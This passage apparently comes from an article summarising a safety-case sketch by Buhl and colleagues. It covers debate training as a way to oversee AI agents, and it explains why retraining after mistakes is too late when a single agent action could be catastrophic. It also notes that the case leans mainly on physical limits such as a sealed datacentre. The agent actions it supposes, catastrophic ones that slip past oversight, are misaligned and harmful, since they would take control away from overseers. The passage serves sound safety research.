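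The sketch also covers only uses where a few mistakes could not cause a disaster. If a single action could be catastrophic, retraining afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent acts, but they are far from confident that this would be enough. Even for the sealed datacentre, they say their argument is "not strong with current techniques". A developer today could cite debate training as supporting evidence, but would have to base most of the case on what the agent is physically able to do.
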